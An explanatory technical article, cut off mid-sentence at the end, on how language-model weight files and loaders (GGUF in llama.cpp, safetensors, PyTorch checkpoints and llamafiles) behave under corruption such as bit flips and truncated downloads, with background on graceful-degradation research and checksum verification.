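# How trained neural networks fail when components break or weights are corrupted

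## How a trained network is stored and run, and the ways it can fail

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions with stored numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they normally stay fixed afterward. A company ships, or a user downloads, a file of weights and the software that calculates with them. Either can suffer damage, for example when a disk returns a wrong byte, a download stops halfway, a memory chip loses a bit, a processor miscalculates, or a server goes offline.

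The effects of damage range from no noticeable change to a model that won't start. Neural networks have had a reputation for tolerating damage since the 1980s. The experiments behind that reputation do support it, but they tested fairly mild kinds of damage.

### From the file to the answer

A language model with 7 billion weights can be stored in a file of about 4 GB, or roughly four and a half bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, which is common after training, the file would be about 14 GB. Quantisation makes the file smaller by storing weights as small integers with a shared scale factor. The file groups the weights into tensors, which are named blocks such as one layer's matrix. A layer is one step of the computation with its own weights. A short header at the front of the file lists each tensor's name, shape and position.

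The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program looks up each token's row in a large table. The row is a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in a common design of this size. The vector then passes through 32 transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again, so an answer of 400 tokens takes about 400 passes through the network.

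Two features of the block strongly affect what happens when something breaks. The first is the residual connection, through which each part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. If one part produces only zeros, the vector passes through unchanged and the rest of the network can still use it. However, a wrong addition is also carried through to the end. The second feature is normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before each part uses it. Suppose damage turns one of the 4,096 numbers into a million while the others stay near 1. The usual method divides the whole vector by its root-mean-square size, here about 15,600, which shrinks the other 4,095 numbers to almost nothing. The oversized number stays in the running total, so the same thing happens in every later block.

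A model of this kind uses nearly all its weights for every token, so a single bad weight can affect the computation hundreds of times in one answer. A wrong token also becomes part of the input for every later token, so one error can lead to others.

### Where damage can strike

When a user starts the model, the loader (the software that reads the file) checks the file's structure and places the weights in memory. The processor then fetches them for each token. Damage can occur anywhere along this path, and how long it lasts depends on where it occurs.

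Damage to the file is permanent and spreads with every copy. Damage to the weights in memory normally lasts until the program reloads them. The program's own instructions are also stored on disk and in memory. They take up far less space than 4 GB of weights, so they are less likely to be corrupted, but a changed instruction can have much stranger effects than a changed weight. A faulty processor can produce wrong results even from correct weights. The fault may be permanent, transient (it happens once) or intermittent (it comes back at irregular intervals). Researchers have studied hardware faults heavily. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review, covers 220 articles from January 2019 to March 2024 alone.

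Finally, a whole machine can fail. The example model fits on one computer, so losing that computer ends the service. Larger models run across many processors, which makes it more likely that at least one will fail. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) calculates that in a supercomputer with 705,024 cores, something breaks about every hour and a half, even if each component runs for a million hours on average before it fails.

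### The possible outcomes

| Outcome | What the user sees | How it could happen to the example model |
|---|---|---|
| No visible effect | The same answers, or differences too small to notice | One weight out of 7 billion moves by a single small step |
| Gradual loss of quality | More mistakes, and higher perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) | Light random noise affects many weights at once |
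| Fluent but wrong output | Good grammar, false content | Damage shifts the scores just enough for a related word to win, "Lyon" in place of "Paris" |
| Incoherent output | One token over and over, or unrelated fragments | A block adds a huge number to the vector, and normalisation flattens everything else |
| Crash | The program stops in the middle of its work | A flipped bit (a stored 0 that becomes 1, or the reverse) alters an instruction, and the operating system ends the program |
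| Refusal to load | An error message before the first token | The download stopped at 3 GB, and the header lists tensors beyond the end of the file |

Refusal to load is usually the best result, even though it looks the most drastic, because the user learns of the damage before relying on any answer. A crash is at least easy to notice. Incoherent text, one form of what engineers call collapse, is obvious to a human reader, though perhaps not to another program that uses the output. Fluent but wrong output is the worst case because a reader cannot easily tell it from the mistakes that an undamaged model makes. It is a form of silent data corruption, meaning wrong data or results that arise without any error message. Damage reported as having "no visible effect" may also have effects that nobody tested for.

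### Where the expectation of graceful degradation came from

Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as damage grows. The idea that neural networks behave this way owes much to connectionism, a movement in psychology and computer science that modelled the mind with networks of simple units. Its landmark publication was Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), and the key argument is in the chapter *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986).

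The chapter contrasts two ways of storing knowledge. In a local representation, each unit stands for one thing, so removing the "cat" unit removes the network's knowledge of cats. In a distributed representation, each thing is represented by a pattern of activity across many units, each unit takes part in many patterns, and each connection holds a little of many memories. Losing one unit should therefore slightly degrade many memories without erasing any of them.

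Hinton and colleagues tried this on a tiny network that linked 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen "meanings" through a middle layer of 20 units. After long training, it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it failed in 140 of 10,000 tests, and the failures were typically spread across several words. The network degraded gracefully, but 83 of the 140 failures were exactly the meaning of another word. Connections among the output units pulled the result towards a familiar pattern, and when the signal was weakened, that pattern was sometimes the wrong one. Fluent but wrong output was therefore already present in the experiment that made the case for graceful degradation. Heavier damage reduced accuracy much more. Random noise on every connection to and from the middle layer cut it from 99.3% to 64.3%, although retraining repaired the network quickly.

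Psychologists found these errors interesting because they resembled those of patients. People with deep dyslexia may read RIVER as "ocean", and a network built by Hinton and Shallice made similar mistakes after simulated lesions. Plaut and Shallice (1993) extended that work in *Deep Dyslexia*. Cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to weights all led to much the same deficits, which encouraged researchers to treat the exact form of damage as unimportant. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) re-examined that assumption in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*. In one of the two models they studied, different kinds of damage had different effects, and the differences depended on statistical properties of the training data.

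Lesion studies normally leave intact the bias weights, which set each unit's firing threshold. Real damage can affect those weights too, which matters when applying the old results to a corrupted file.

Outside the field, the claim became simpler. Coyne (2023), in *Imperfect patterns*, quotes the connectionists' statement that retrieval "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage", and contrasts this with a bug in a conventional program. The contrast is fair for the networks the connectionists had in mind, but it does not cover the conventional program that has to load and run the network.

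### What "Optimal Brain Damage" showed

The other famous source is an engineering paper, *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted smaller networks, so they needed to know which of the 2,578 adjustable weights they could delete from a network that read handwritten digits.

Testing every deletion separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect. If a weight moves by an amount d, the network's error changes by roughly gd + hd²/2, where g is the slope of the error in that direction and h is its curvature. At the end of training the slope is close to zero, which leaves only the curvature term. Deleting a weight of size u means moving it by −u, so the predicted increase in error, which they call the weight's saliency, is hu²/2. This estimate ignores interactions between weights, and it stayed accurate only until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%.

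Le Cun and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest saliency and then retrained the network. This deleted about 1,500 weights, some 60% of the total, with almost no loss of performance on training or test data. When they deleted weights at random, the results were so bad that they could not draw the curves on the same scale. The network survived the first kind of deletion because they chose the weights carefully and retrained it afterwards, neither of which happens when weights are lost by accident. Even choosing carefully is hard. Hassibi and Stork (1992) report in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* that Optimal Brain Damage, the method Le Cun and colleagues used, often removes the wrong weights.

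Still, trained networks do have spare weights. *When Neurons Fail* attributes a network's ability to lose neurons to over-provisioning, since designers rarely build the smallest network that would do the job because they don't know how small it could be. But spare capacity helps only if the work is spread across neurons. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) compares two extreme cases: a network whose output is the average of n identical neurons, and one whose output copies a single neuron and ignores the rest. If each neuron fails with probability p, the average loss of output is the same in both. With 1,000 neurons, though, one failure in the averaging network shifts the output by 0.1%. In the copying network, 999 of the possible single failures have no effect and the remaining one wipes out the output,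 which an average over many random faults can hide.

Scepticism was well established by then. In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, Piuri (2001) simulated faults in networks of several sizes and found that even single errors mattered, and that retraining did not fully remove their effect. He did find some natural protection, because the neurons he studied flatten large inputs, so an error may disappear if the neuron it reaches is already near its limit. Many current language models use functions with no upper limit, which weakens this protection. Piuri also objected that earlier methods for making networks robust assumed small errors, when errors in digital hardware are often large. By 2019 researchers were writing of "graceless degradation". *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (2024) cites an experiment in which faults in a few critical intermediate outputs sharply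 reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier.

### Graceful degradation is not fault tolerance

People often use "graceful degradation" and "fault tolerance" interchangeably, but Kulakov and colleagues separate them. A system degrades gracefully if it keeps delivering acceptable, though possibly worse, results as faults accumulate. It is fault tolerant if it continues to meet its specification despite the faults. A model whose test score drops from 80% to 78% to 75% degrades gracefully, but it is not fault tolerant if its owner needs 79%. A network may also maintain its performance up to some level of damage and then fail abruptly, in which case it is fault tolerant below that level but does not degrade gracefully above it. Neither term covers the ability to cope with noisy input. A model that reads blurred digits well may still fail when one of its weights changes.

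El-Mhamdi and colleagues define fault tolerance in terms of a tolerable extra loss ε and a tolerable risk δ. A network is fault tolerant, for a stated kind of random failure, if the probability that the extra loss reaches ε is no greater than δ. They also prove that computing the expected error, even approximately, is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. In practice, engineers instead use fault injection, in which they deliberately damage the model many times and measure the effects.

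### What decides the outcome

The effect of damage depends largely on where it occurs. A wrong number in a rare token's row of the embedding table has no effect until that token appears, while a wrong normalisation weight affects every token in every answer. Damage to the file header may prevent the loader from finding a tensor at all.

The size of the change matters just as much. In the approximation behind Optimal Brain Damage, a change ten times as large increases the error a hundred times as much, but the approximation holds only for small changes. Old lesion studies mostly set weights to zero or added moderate noise, so their results are a poor guide to the effects of a flipped bit, which can make a stored number enormously larger.

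Error-correcting memory can repair a small error before the processor uses the affected number. A checksum is a short value, computed from the data, that almost certainly changes if the data change by accident. It lets the loader reject a damaged file, even if the damage would have been harmless. Without a checksum, damage that leaves the header and file length intact can go undetected and enter the computation.

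## Damaged model files: what stops loading and what gets through

A loader can reject a damaged file only if the damage breaks something it checks. In the common formats, the checks cover the file's structure: which tensors it holds, what shape they have, and where each one starts and ends. Almost none of the checks cover the weights themselves, which make up nearly the whole file.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Llamafile packs the same format into a program file. Safetensors comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, has its own older format, a ZIP archive.

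### How llama.cpp reads a GGUF file

A GGUF file starts with the four letters GGUF, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of settings, according to *gguf.md*, the copy of the format's specification included with Debian Linux. The settings follow, each with a name, a type and a value. They include the size of the network and the vocabulary of the tokeniser, the part that splits text into tokens. An entry for each tensor comes next, with its name, shape, number type and offset (its starting position in the data). The weights fill the rest of the file. The format has no field for a checksum.

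Searchfox, a site for browsing Mozilla's source code, has a late-2025 copy of the code that reads everything before the weights in a model file. The code checks the first four letters and stops with "invalid magic characters" if one is wrong. It then checks the version number, which is currently 3 and is stored in 32 bits. Flipping any one of 31 of those bits produces a number that the code rejects. Flipping the other bit changes 3 to 2, an older version that the code still accepts, and the file loads normally.

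The reader rejects settings with duplicate names, unknown types or impossible lengths. The alignment setting, which controls the padding between tensors, must be a power of two, and this rule happens to catch every single-bit flip in its value. In binary, a power of two has exactly one 1. Flipping that bit gives zero, and flipping any other bit gives a number with two 1s, so the reader rejects the value in either case.

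Each tensor needs a unique name, no more than four dimensions and a known number type. The most useful check is that every tensor starts exactly where the previous one ended, after padding. The reader calculates that position from the shapes and types, so a wrong shape usually shows up as a wrong offset for the next tensor.

Hugging Face's *GGUF tensor-offset out-of-bounds PoC* provides a 160-byte test file in which a tensor has the offset 4,294,967,296. That number is 2³², which differs by one bit from 0, where the first tensor should start. The Python reader for GGUF stops with the error "cannot reshape array of size 0 into shape (1,)", which wouldn't help most users find the problem. The code on Searchfox would also reject the file, but its error message includes the offset found and the offset expected.

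After this stage, llama.cpp builds the network that the settings describe and looks up each tensor by name. According to its source file, *llama model loader.cpp*, loading stops if a required tensor is missing or has the wrong shape. In *llama_model_load*, Hugging Face user quantumalchemy posted the error "check_tensor_dims: tensor 'token_embd.weight' not found". The post gives no cause, but one wrong letter in the tensor's name would produce that message. A damaged name could hide an optional tensor without causing this error. The loader guards against that by comparing the number of tensors it used with the number in the file.

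It also compares the end of each tensor with the length of the file, which catches a download that stopped halfway.

The checks can have bugs. The file-reading code on Searchfox rejects negative dimensions but allows zero, then divides by some of the dimensions. The number 4,096 has only one 1 in binary, so a single bit flip can turn a matrix's row count from 4,096 to zero and crash the program on a typical PC. An unreviewed July 2026 report on Hugging Face describes the same flaw. Another unreviewed report, Hugging Face's *llama.cpp GGUF loader*, describes a crash when the layer count is far too high.

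Some of these bugs can have worse effects than a crash. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a miscalculated size that could make the program reading the file access memory outside its own data. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* describes a similar flaw caused by an oversized vocabulary entry. The developers have fixed both. These flaws were found with deliberately malformed files, and accidental damage would rarely trigger them.

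### What the safetensors library checks

The layout of a safetensors file is simpler. According to the library's documentation, Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON, a text format for structured data, and must begin with a curly bracket. It lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and where its data begin and end. The weights follow the header and fill the rest of the file.

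A flipped bit in the length field makes the library read too much or too little text, and the JSON then normally fails to parse. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, the library refuses headers over 100 MB, so a file with a flip in one of the higher bits fails to load at once. The header may end in spaces, and a length that is slightly too short might cut off only those. The library would still reject that file, because the tensors must cover the data completely, without holes, according to Docs.rs. This rule is meant to prevent files that are valid in two formats at once, and a 2026 copy of the documentation on GitLink still includes it.

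The same rule catches truncation, because the last tensor in a shortened file ends beyond the end of the data. The library reports this error as MetadataIncompleteBuffer. However, the format has no checksum, and the library does not check the weights' values, which may even include infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation).

A changed letter in a tensor's name leaves the file's JSON valid, so the library that reads the file accepts it. The result then depends on the program loading the weights. PyTorch's function for copying weights into a network stops by default if a name is missing. Hugging Face's Transformers library normally prints a warning, fills the missing tensor with new random numbers and continues. A user who overlooks the warning then has a model with one untrained matrix.

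### PyTorch's ZIP checkpoints

PyTorch saves a model as a ZIP archive with one entry for each block of weights and another that describes how to assemble them. A ZIP archive has its table of contents, called the central directory, at the end. A truncated file has lost it, so loading fails before PyTorch reads any weights. The resulting error, "PytorchStreamReader failed reading zip archive: failed finding central directory", is common on support forums. In *Getting RuntimeError While Loading Model Weights*, a user who could save and reload weights locally got this error with a file that had apparently become corrupt on EC2, Amazon's cloud service. In *OSError*, another user found that the file was corrupt and suspected that downloading and re-uploading it had caused the damage. A third user, on GitHub, was advised to delete the stored copy and run the program again.

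Later error messages can be misleading. In a log on Hugging Face, the ZIP error came first. The software then tried to read the same file as text, which produced a UnicodeDecodeError. Someone who looked only at the second error would suspect a text encoding problem.

Unlike GGUF and safetensors, ZIP includes checksums. Each entry has a CRC-32, a 32-bit value that always changes if one bit of the entry flips, and Python's standard ZIP reader checks it. In a GitHub issue, llama.cpp's conversion script was reading a PyTorch checkpoint when it stopped with the error "Bad CRC-32 for file 'archive/data/13'", which identifies the entry that failed the check. One participant reported that a newer version of the script fixed the problem and another that it did not, so a damaged file may not have been the cause every time.

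PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, apparently doesn't enforce these checksums, since it still opens checkpoints that PyTorch saved without calculating them. Other checks depend on how the user loads the file. Hugging Face's *PyTorch mmap weights_only security PoC* contains a malformed archive that torch.load rejects in its normal mode but accepts in memory-mapped mode, where the operating system fetches parts of the file as the program needs them. The test used PyTorch 2.12.1, and nobody has reviewed it.

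### Four kinds of damage in each format

| Damage | GGUF in llama.cpp | Safetensors | PyTorch checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The download stops early | Refusal, because a tensor ends beyond the end of the file | Refusal, for the same reason | Refusal, because the central directory is missing |
| One bit flips in the header or directory | Nearly always refusal, rarely a crash or no effect | Usually refusal, but a changed tensor name may cause only a warning | Usually refusal, though some fields, such as timestamps, have no effect |
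| One bit flips in the tokeniser or settings | Refusal, a silent change or no effect, depending on the entry | Usually in separate text files: refusal if the text no longer parses, otherwise often a silent change | Usually the same as for safetensors |
| One bit flips in the weights | Loads without any message | Loads without any message | Apparently loads without any message, though Python's ZIP reader would report a bad CRC-32 |

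The first row assumes that the file is too short, but some download programs reserve the full length at the start and fill it in as data arrive. If the download stops early, the file has the right length but has zeros in place of the missing weights. Zero is a valid weight, so a GGUF or safetensors file passes every structural check. A PyTorch file would still fail, unless its last part had already arrived.

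### Damage to settings and the tokeniser

A wrong setting stops llama.cpp from loading a model if something else in the file has to match that setting. For example, if the layer count changes from 32 to 33, the loader looks for the tensors of a 33rd layer and doesn't find them. A file with damaged licence text still loads, since nothing else has to match that text, and the damage is harmless.

Settings are dangerous when they affect the calculation but not the shape of any tensor. Many of these are optional, and if damage changes the name of an optional setting, llama.cpp uses a default without reporting a problem. For instance, Llama 3 models use a base of 500,000 to encode the positions of tokens, while llama.cpp's default is 10,000. A Llama 3 file with one wrong letter in that setting's name would load, but the model would encode the distances between tokens incorrectly.

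The specification allows only 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no setting and treats any other value as a sign of an invalid file or a faulty reader, but the code on Searchfox accepts any non-zero value as "yes". Flipping any one of the eight bits in a "no" therefore silently turns it into a "yes", whereas a strict reader would catch seven of those eight flips.

In a GGUF file, the tokeniser takes up most of the space before the weights. It stores each token as an 8-byte length followed by the token's text. If a length is wrong, the loader starts reading later data from the wrong position, soon reaches an impossibly large number, and stops. If a bit flips in the text itself, the file still loads. For example, if the token "Paris" becomes "Qaris", the network still calculates correctly, but the program prints "Qaris" whenever the model outputs that token. When a user types "Paris", the tokeniser no longer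 finds the whole word and splits it into smaller pieces. Each token also has a type code, and one flipped bit can change 1 (normal) into 3 (control). Programs usually hide control tokens, so the word would be missing from the output.

Models in the other two formats usually come with separate JSON files for these data, where a flip changes a character. Losing a bracket or a quotation mark makes the file unreadable, but one digit can easily become another. Many models' configurations contain 1e-05, a small constant that prevents division by zero during normalisation. A single flip can turn the 5 into a 1, which makes the constant 0.1. If the numbers in a vector are around 0.02, normalisation should bring them to about 1, but with the damaged constant they reach only about 0.06. A flip can also change a layer count of 30 to 20. Transformers would then build a network without the last ten layers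 and warn that it had not used some of the weights, whereas llama.cpp would refuse to load the model.

### The optional check of weight values

llama.cpp can examine the weights as it loads them. Debian's manual page describes the option --check-tensors as "check model tensor data for invalid values (default: false)". The commit that introduced it, llama.cpp's *add basic tensor data validation function*, confirms that the check is off by default and adds that the quantisation tool always runs it. A file therefore normally passes this check when someone creates it, but not each time someone loads it. If the check fails, the loader stops and reports that the tensor "has invalid data".

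The check counts only infinite or NaN values as invalid, so it misses most damage. In a quantised tensor, every bit pattern in the small integers is a valid integer, so only the scale factors can fail the check, and a single flip rarely makes them fail. Scale factors are often 16-bit numbers with five exponent bits, which set the number's order of magnitude. The number is infinite or NaN only when all five are ones. A scale of 0.005 has the exponent 00111. The worst flip changes it to 10111, which multiplies the scale by 65,536 to about 328. This is disastrous for the weights in the group, but it passes the check. The check works better for values between 1 and 2, which are common among normalisation weights, because their exponents are one flip away from all ones.

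### Where a random flip lands

A programmer's tutorial on Zenn prints the header of a real safetensors file, that of SmolLM-135M, a small language model. The header is 30,368 bytes long, or 30,376 with the length field. The first tensor has 49,152 rows of 576 numbers, each of which takes 4 bytes, so it occupies 113,246,208 bytes by itself. All 135 million or so weights take about 540 million bytes. The chance that a random flip hits the header is therefore

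30,376 / (540,000,000 + 30,376) ≈ 0.0056%,

or about 1 in 17,800. In every other case it hits the weights, where structural checks can't detect it. It would take about 12,300 random flips to have an even chance that at least one lands in the header.

A GGUF file is slightly more exposed because it contains the tokeniser. In the 4 GB example model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token's length, text, score and type code take up about 22 bytes, or 0.7 MB for the whole vocabulary. About one random flip in 5,700 would land there. The structural checks are therefore good at catching truncated files but miss almost all random flips.

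### Which regions are most sensitive

These odds treat all bits alike. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, looked for the most harmful bits instead. They searched GGUF versions of Qwen and DeepSeek models and selected 15 bits, five for each of three effects: weaker reasoning, false statements and harmful content. Fifteen random bits served as a comparison. They report these averages by region:

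| Region of the damaged bits | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 0% | 100 |
| Metadata (settings) | 0% | 100 |
| Output layer | 24.3% | 89.2 |
| Embedding table | 38.1% | 58.3 |
| Attention | 29.3% | 75.4 |
| Feed-forward | 18.3% | 34.1 |

The zeros for the header and metadata mean that the models did not run, and the perplexity of 100 is presumably a placeholder. These values can't apply to every bit in those regions, since a version number of 2 or a misspelt licence does no harm. Yan and colleagues say damage to the output layer is the worst overall, but in their figures the feed-forward layers have the lowest accuracy and, oddly, the best perplexity.

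The paper's abstract claims that a single flip cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. The body of the paper doesn't include that result, and reports 0% only for flips in the header and metadata. The 0% in the abstract may therefore describe a model that failed to start. Among the groups of selected bits, the lowest average accuracy is 5.2%, for bits chosen to produce harmful content, compared with 57.3% for random bits. The number of flips behind each average is also unclear, because the description of the set-up mentions units of 500. If 73.5% was the undamaged accuracy on the same questions, the random flips lowered accuracy by about 16 points, which would be surprising for only 15 bits among billions.

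Yan and colleagues also damaged models of different sizes. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights had an accuracy of 4.8% and one with 70 billion had 58.4%. They attribute the difference to the larger model's spare capacity. But the same number of flips is about 47 times as dense in the smaller model, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to size and how much to density. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 40.7% after 500 flips to 15.3% after 5,000.

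The paper is a preprint, and these inconsistencies make its exact numbers unreliable. But the loader code is consistent with the paper's finding that some damage stops a model while other damage lets it run badly.

### How a published SHA-256 value exposes silent damage

SHA-256 produces a 256-bit checksum from a file of any length. The publisher posts the checksum of the good file, and the user compares it with the checksum of the copy they received. The chance that accidental damage leaves the checksum unchanged is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. For SmolLM-135M, this comparison covers all 4.3 billion bits, including the weights, which the safetensors library doesn't check.

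llama.cpp includes a script that checks model files against a list of checksums called SHA256SUMS, but it can detect a damaged file only if the user runs it separately. Its output is easy to misread. It marks a valid file with a V in one column and a missing file with an X in another, and leaves both columns blank if the file exists but its checksum is wrong.

Download tools differ in whether they check files for damage by default. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, verifies the SHA-256 value when it downloads a model. So does Git LFS, an extension of the version-control program Git that handles large files. PyTorch's function for downloading weights from a web address can compare the file's SHA-256 value with the partial value in the filename, but this check is off by default.

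Checking a file's SHA-256 value at download doesn't detect later damage on the disk, so a server that keeps the same file for months needs to repeat the check. The check also doesn't cover the copy of the weights in memory. A matching value shows only that the user has the same file as the publisher. If someone quantises a damaged model and publishes the result with a new SHA-256 value, every download will match that value despite containing the damage.

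## Executables that carry the weights as data

A llamafile is a single executable that bundles a language model's GGUF file with a version of llama.cpp to run it. Users can download and start it without installing anything. The weights are still data, and the same code could run a different model. Damage can hit the program code or the packaging that joins it to the weights, as well as the weights themselves, but random damage nearly always hits the weights. The packaging also changes what happens when a download is truncated or settings are damaged, and it adds reasons why an undamaged file may not start.

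### Building a llamafile

In *Introducing llamafile*, Hood and Tunney announced the project for Mozilla in 2023. Llamafile combines llama.cpp with Cosmopolitan Libc, Tunney's library for compiling a C program once and running it on several operating systems. According to *Technical details* in the project's documentation, the developers compile llama.cpp twice, once for Intel and AMD processors and once for ARM. They put both versions behind a launcher that works as both a Windows program and a Unix shell script.

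Tunney (2020), in *αcτµαlly pδrταblε εxεcµταblε*, explains how one file can be a Windows program, a Unix shell script and a ZIP archive. Windows programs start with the letters `MZ`. The file starts with `MZqFpD='`, which Windows accepts and a Unix shell reads as the start of quoted text. The shell skips the binary data up to the closing quotation mark and runs the commands after it. A ZIP archive fits in the same file because its directory is at the end, so other data can come before it.

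*Creating a llamafile*, the project's build guide, uses the small language model Qwen3-0.6B as its example. The user copies the llamafile program and runs a tool called zipalign, which adds two files to the archive. These are the GGUF file and .args, which lists default arguments one per line, including the path to the weights and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Zipalign stores the weights uncompressed and starts them at the boundary of a page, the small unit, often 4 KB, in which an operating system manages memory. Some graphics processors can use the weights directly only if they are aligned this way.

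### How the program starts and finds its weights

On Linux, a llamafile starts in five steps:

1. The shell runs the script at the start of the file. The script copies a loader program of about 8 KB into a hidden file in the user's temporary or home folder, and starts it.
2. The loader finds the program's header. Tunney (2022), in *APE Loader*, describes how it scans the first 4,096 bytes for a command that spells out this header as a series of number codes.
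3. The loader uses the header to map the program code into memory, so the operating system fetches each page from disk only when the program first uses it.
4. llama.cpp starts with the arguments in .args. The path to the weights begins with /zip/, which refers to the archive inside the program's own file.
5. The program opens its own file again, looks up the weights in the ZIP directory and maps them too.

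Windows skips the first three steps because it can run the file as a native program.

Mapping also lets a large model start quickly. Tunney (2023), announcing the mapped loader for llama.cpp, wrote that the weights file loads instantly, although the user still has to wait while the model processes the prompt. The examples in the build guide switch mapping off with --no-mmap, so that llama.cpp copies the weights into ordinary memory at the start. If the disk is failing, an unreadable sector should then interrupt loading, whereas with mapping it may crash the program in the middle of an answer.

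### The unused checksum

A llamafile stores its weights in a ZIP archive, so it contains a CRC-32 checksum for them, which a separate GGUF file lacks. The program almost certainly doesn't verify this checksum at start-up. Verification would require reading every byte of the weights, which takes about two seconds for 4 GB on a disk that delivers 2 GB per second. *Technical details* states that a llamafile runs inference on its weights "in milliseconds", and describes no checksum step between finding the weights and mapping them. The conclusion that the program skips verification is inferred from the design, and a particular release could behave differently.

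Ordinary ZIP programs can open the archive if they support ZIP64, the extension for very large files. Users can check the weights and the default arguments themselves with the command `unzip -t`, which compares every file in the archive with its CRC-32. This check doesn't cover the launcher or the compiled program, which lie outside the archived files. A published SHA-256 value for the whole executable covers those parts too.

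### What damage does in each region

No fault-injection tests of llamafiles appear to have been published, so most of the outcomes below are inferred from the design. The exceptions come from two reports about the code that reads the archive.

**Launcher and program headers.** The number codes for the Linux header begin with \177, the first byte of every Linux program. One flipped bit can change this to \176, and the loader then won't recognise or start the program. Each operating system reads different parts of the launcher, so damage to the Windows header could stop the file from running on Windows without affecting Linux. Nisi, Graziano and colleagues note in *Lost in the Loader* that operating systems, antivirus software and analysis tools often interpret the same Windows program file slightly differently, so a file that opens in an analysis tool may still fail to run on Windows.

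The loader that the script copied to the user's disk can also be damaged. If the script reuses an existing copy, a damaged one would stop every llamafile that relies on it. Deleting the hidden loader file would fix the problem, but downloading the model again wouldn't.

A bit flip in the inference code can crash the program, change its calculations or do nothing. On Intel and AMD processors, the AVX instruction that adds eight pairs of numbers differs by one bit from the one that multiplies them. If a flip changed addition to multiplication where the code sums partial results in a matrix multiplication, the model could produce nonsense with no error message, even though its weights are intact. The instruction codes for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" also differ by one bit, so a flip can reverse a test and make the loader reject good files and accept bad ones.

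Much of the code in a llamafile never runs on a given computer. An Intel machine doesn't use the ARM version of llama.cpp. The Intel and AMD version contains several variants of its main calculations for older and newer processors, and picks one when it runs. A damaged llamafile could therefore work on one PC and fail on another. Damage to the code that handles images would go unnoticed until someone gave the model an image.

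**ZIP directory and file headers.** The directory lists the name and position of each file in the archive. If corruption changes a letter in the weights file's name, the name no longer matches the path in .args, and the program reports a missing file.

Viridis North's *LLF-002*, an unconfirmed report from a security company, describes how a wrong entry count can crash the program. The test file has one entry but records 100. The program uses that count without checking it, so after reading the one real entry, it continues into memory it hasn't filled. Accidental damage is less likely to cause this because the ZIP format stores the count twice, and a reader that compares the two values will detect a change to only one of them.

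Each archived file also has its own short header just before its data, and the program has to add up two 16-bit lengths in this header to work out where the weights begin. *Llamafile ZIP Parser Crash PoC*, another unconfirmed report, describes a 132-byte file that crashes llamafile 0.10.0 immediately because the lengths in its header are excessive and put the calculated position far beyond the end of the file. The result would probably be milder in a real llamafile, because the two lengths can move the starting position by at most 131,070 bytes, which is still well inside a 4 GB file. llama.cpp checks for the letters GGUF at that position and would not load the model without them.

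In the Qwen3 example, the default arguments in .args take up about 155 bytes, and the effect of a single bit flip depends on which character it hits. If a flip turns "--temp" into "--temq", the program stops because it doesn't recognize the option. If a flip changes the temperature from 0.6 to 8.6, the program starts normally but chooses almost evenly among the tokens that its other settings allow. The text then drifts off topic even though the network calculates every score correctly, and someone reading it would probably suspect the weights. The program would catch this error only if it verified a checksum of .args, and the documentation doesn't mention such a check.

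The bundled copy of llama.cpp reads the weights as an ordinary GGUF file, so a flipped bit in a weight goes undetected and affects the answers just as it would without the packaging.

### The same weights in a separate file

| Damage | Llamafile | Separate GGUF file with llama.cpp installed | Evidence for the llamafile outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The download stops early | The program may start, but it can't find its arguments or weights | Refusal, because a tensor ends beyond the end of the file | Inferred |
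| The file has its full length, but the last part is all zeros | The same as above, because the ZIP directory is missing | Loads without any message | Inferred |
| One bit flips in the launcher | Fails to start on one or more systems, or no effect | The model file has no launcher | Inferred |
| One bit flips in the inference code | Crash, wrong output or no effect, for this model only | The same, but for every model that the program runs | Inferred |
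| One bit flips in the ZIP directory or a file header | Missing weights, refusal or a crash | The model file has no ZIP directory | Crashes documented in unconfirmed reports, the rest inferred |
| One bit flips in the default arguments | An error message or a silent change in behaviour | The same, if the user keeps the arguments in a script | Inferred |
| One bit flips in the weights | Loads without any message | Loads without any message | Inferred |

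The second row shows an advantage of the packaging. Like a PyTorch checkpoint, a llamafile needs the ZIP directory at its end, so an incomplete download fails visibly unless the directory has already arrived. But the error is likely to be about a missing model, so a user may not realise that the download is incomplete.

The fourth row shows a disadvantage of llamafiles. When an installed copy of llama.cpp has damaged code, every model it runs behaves strangely, which suggests that the program is at fault. Damaged code in a llamafile affects only the one model packaged with it, so the fault looks like damage to the weights.

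### How many random flips would hit code

*llamafile lets you distribute and run LLMs with a single file*, a 2024 version of the project's introduction, offers a 3.97 GB llamafile containing LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about images. About one in a million random bit flips in this file would land in the first 4,096 bytes, where the Linux loader looks for the program header.

The size of the program varies between releases, but each 10 MB of it would receive

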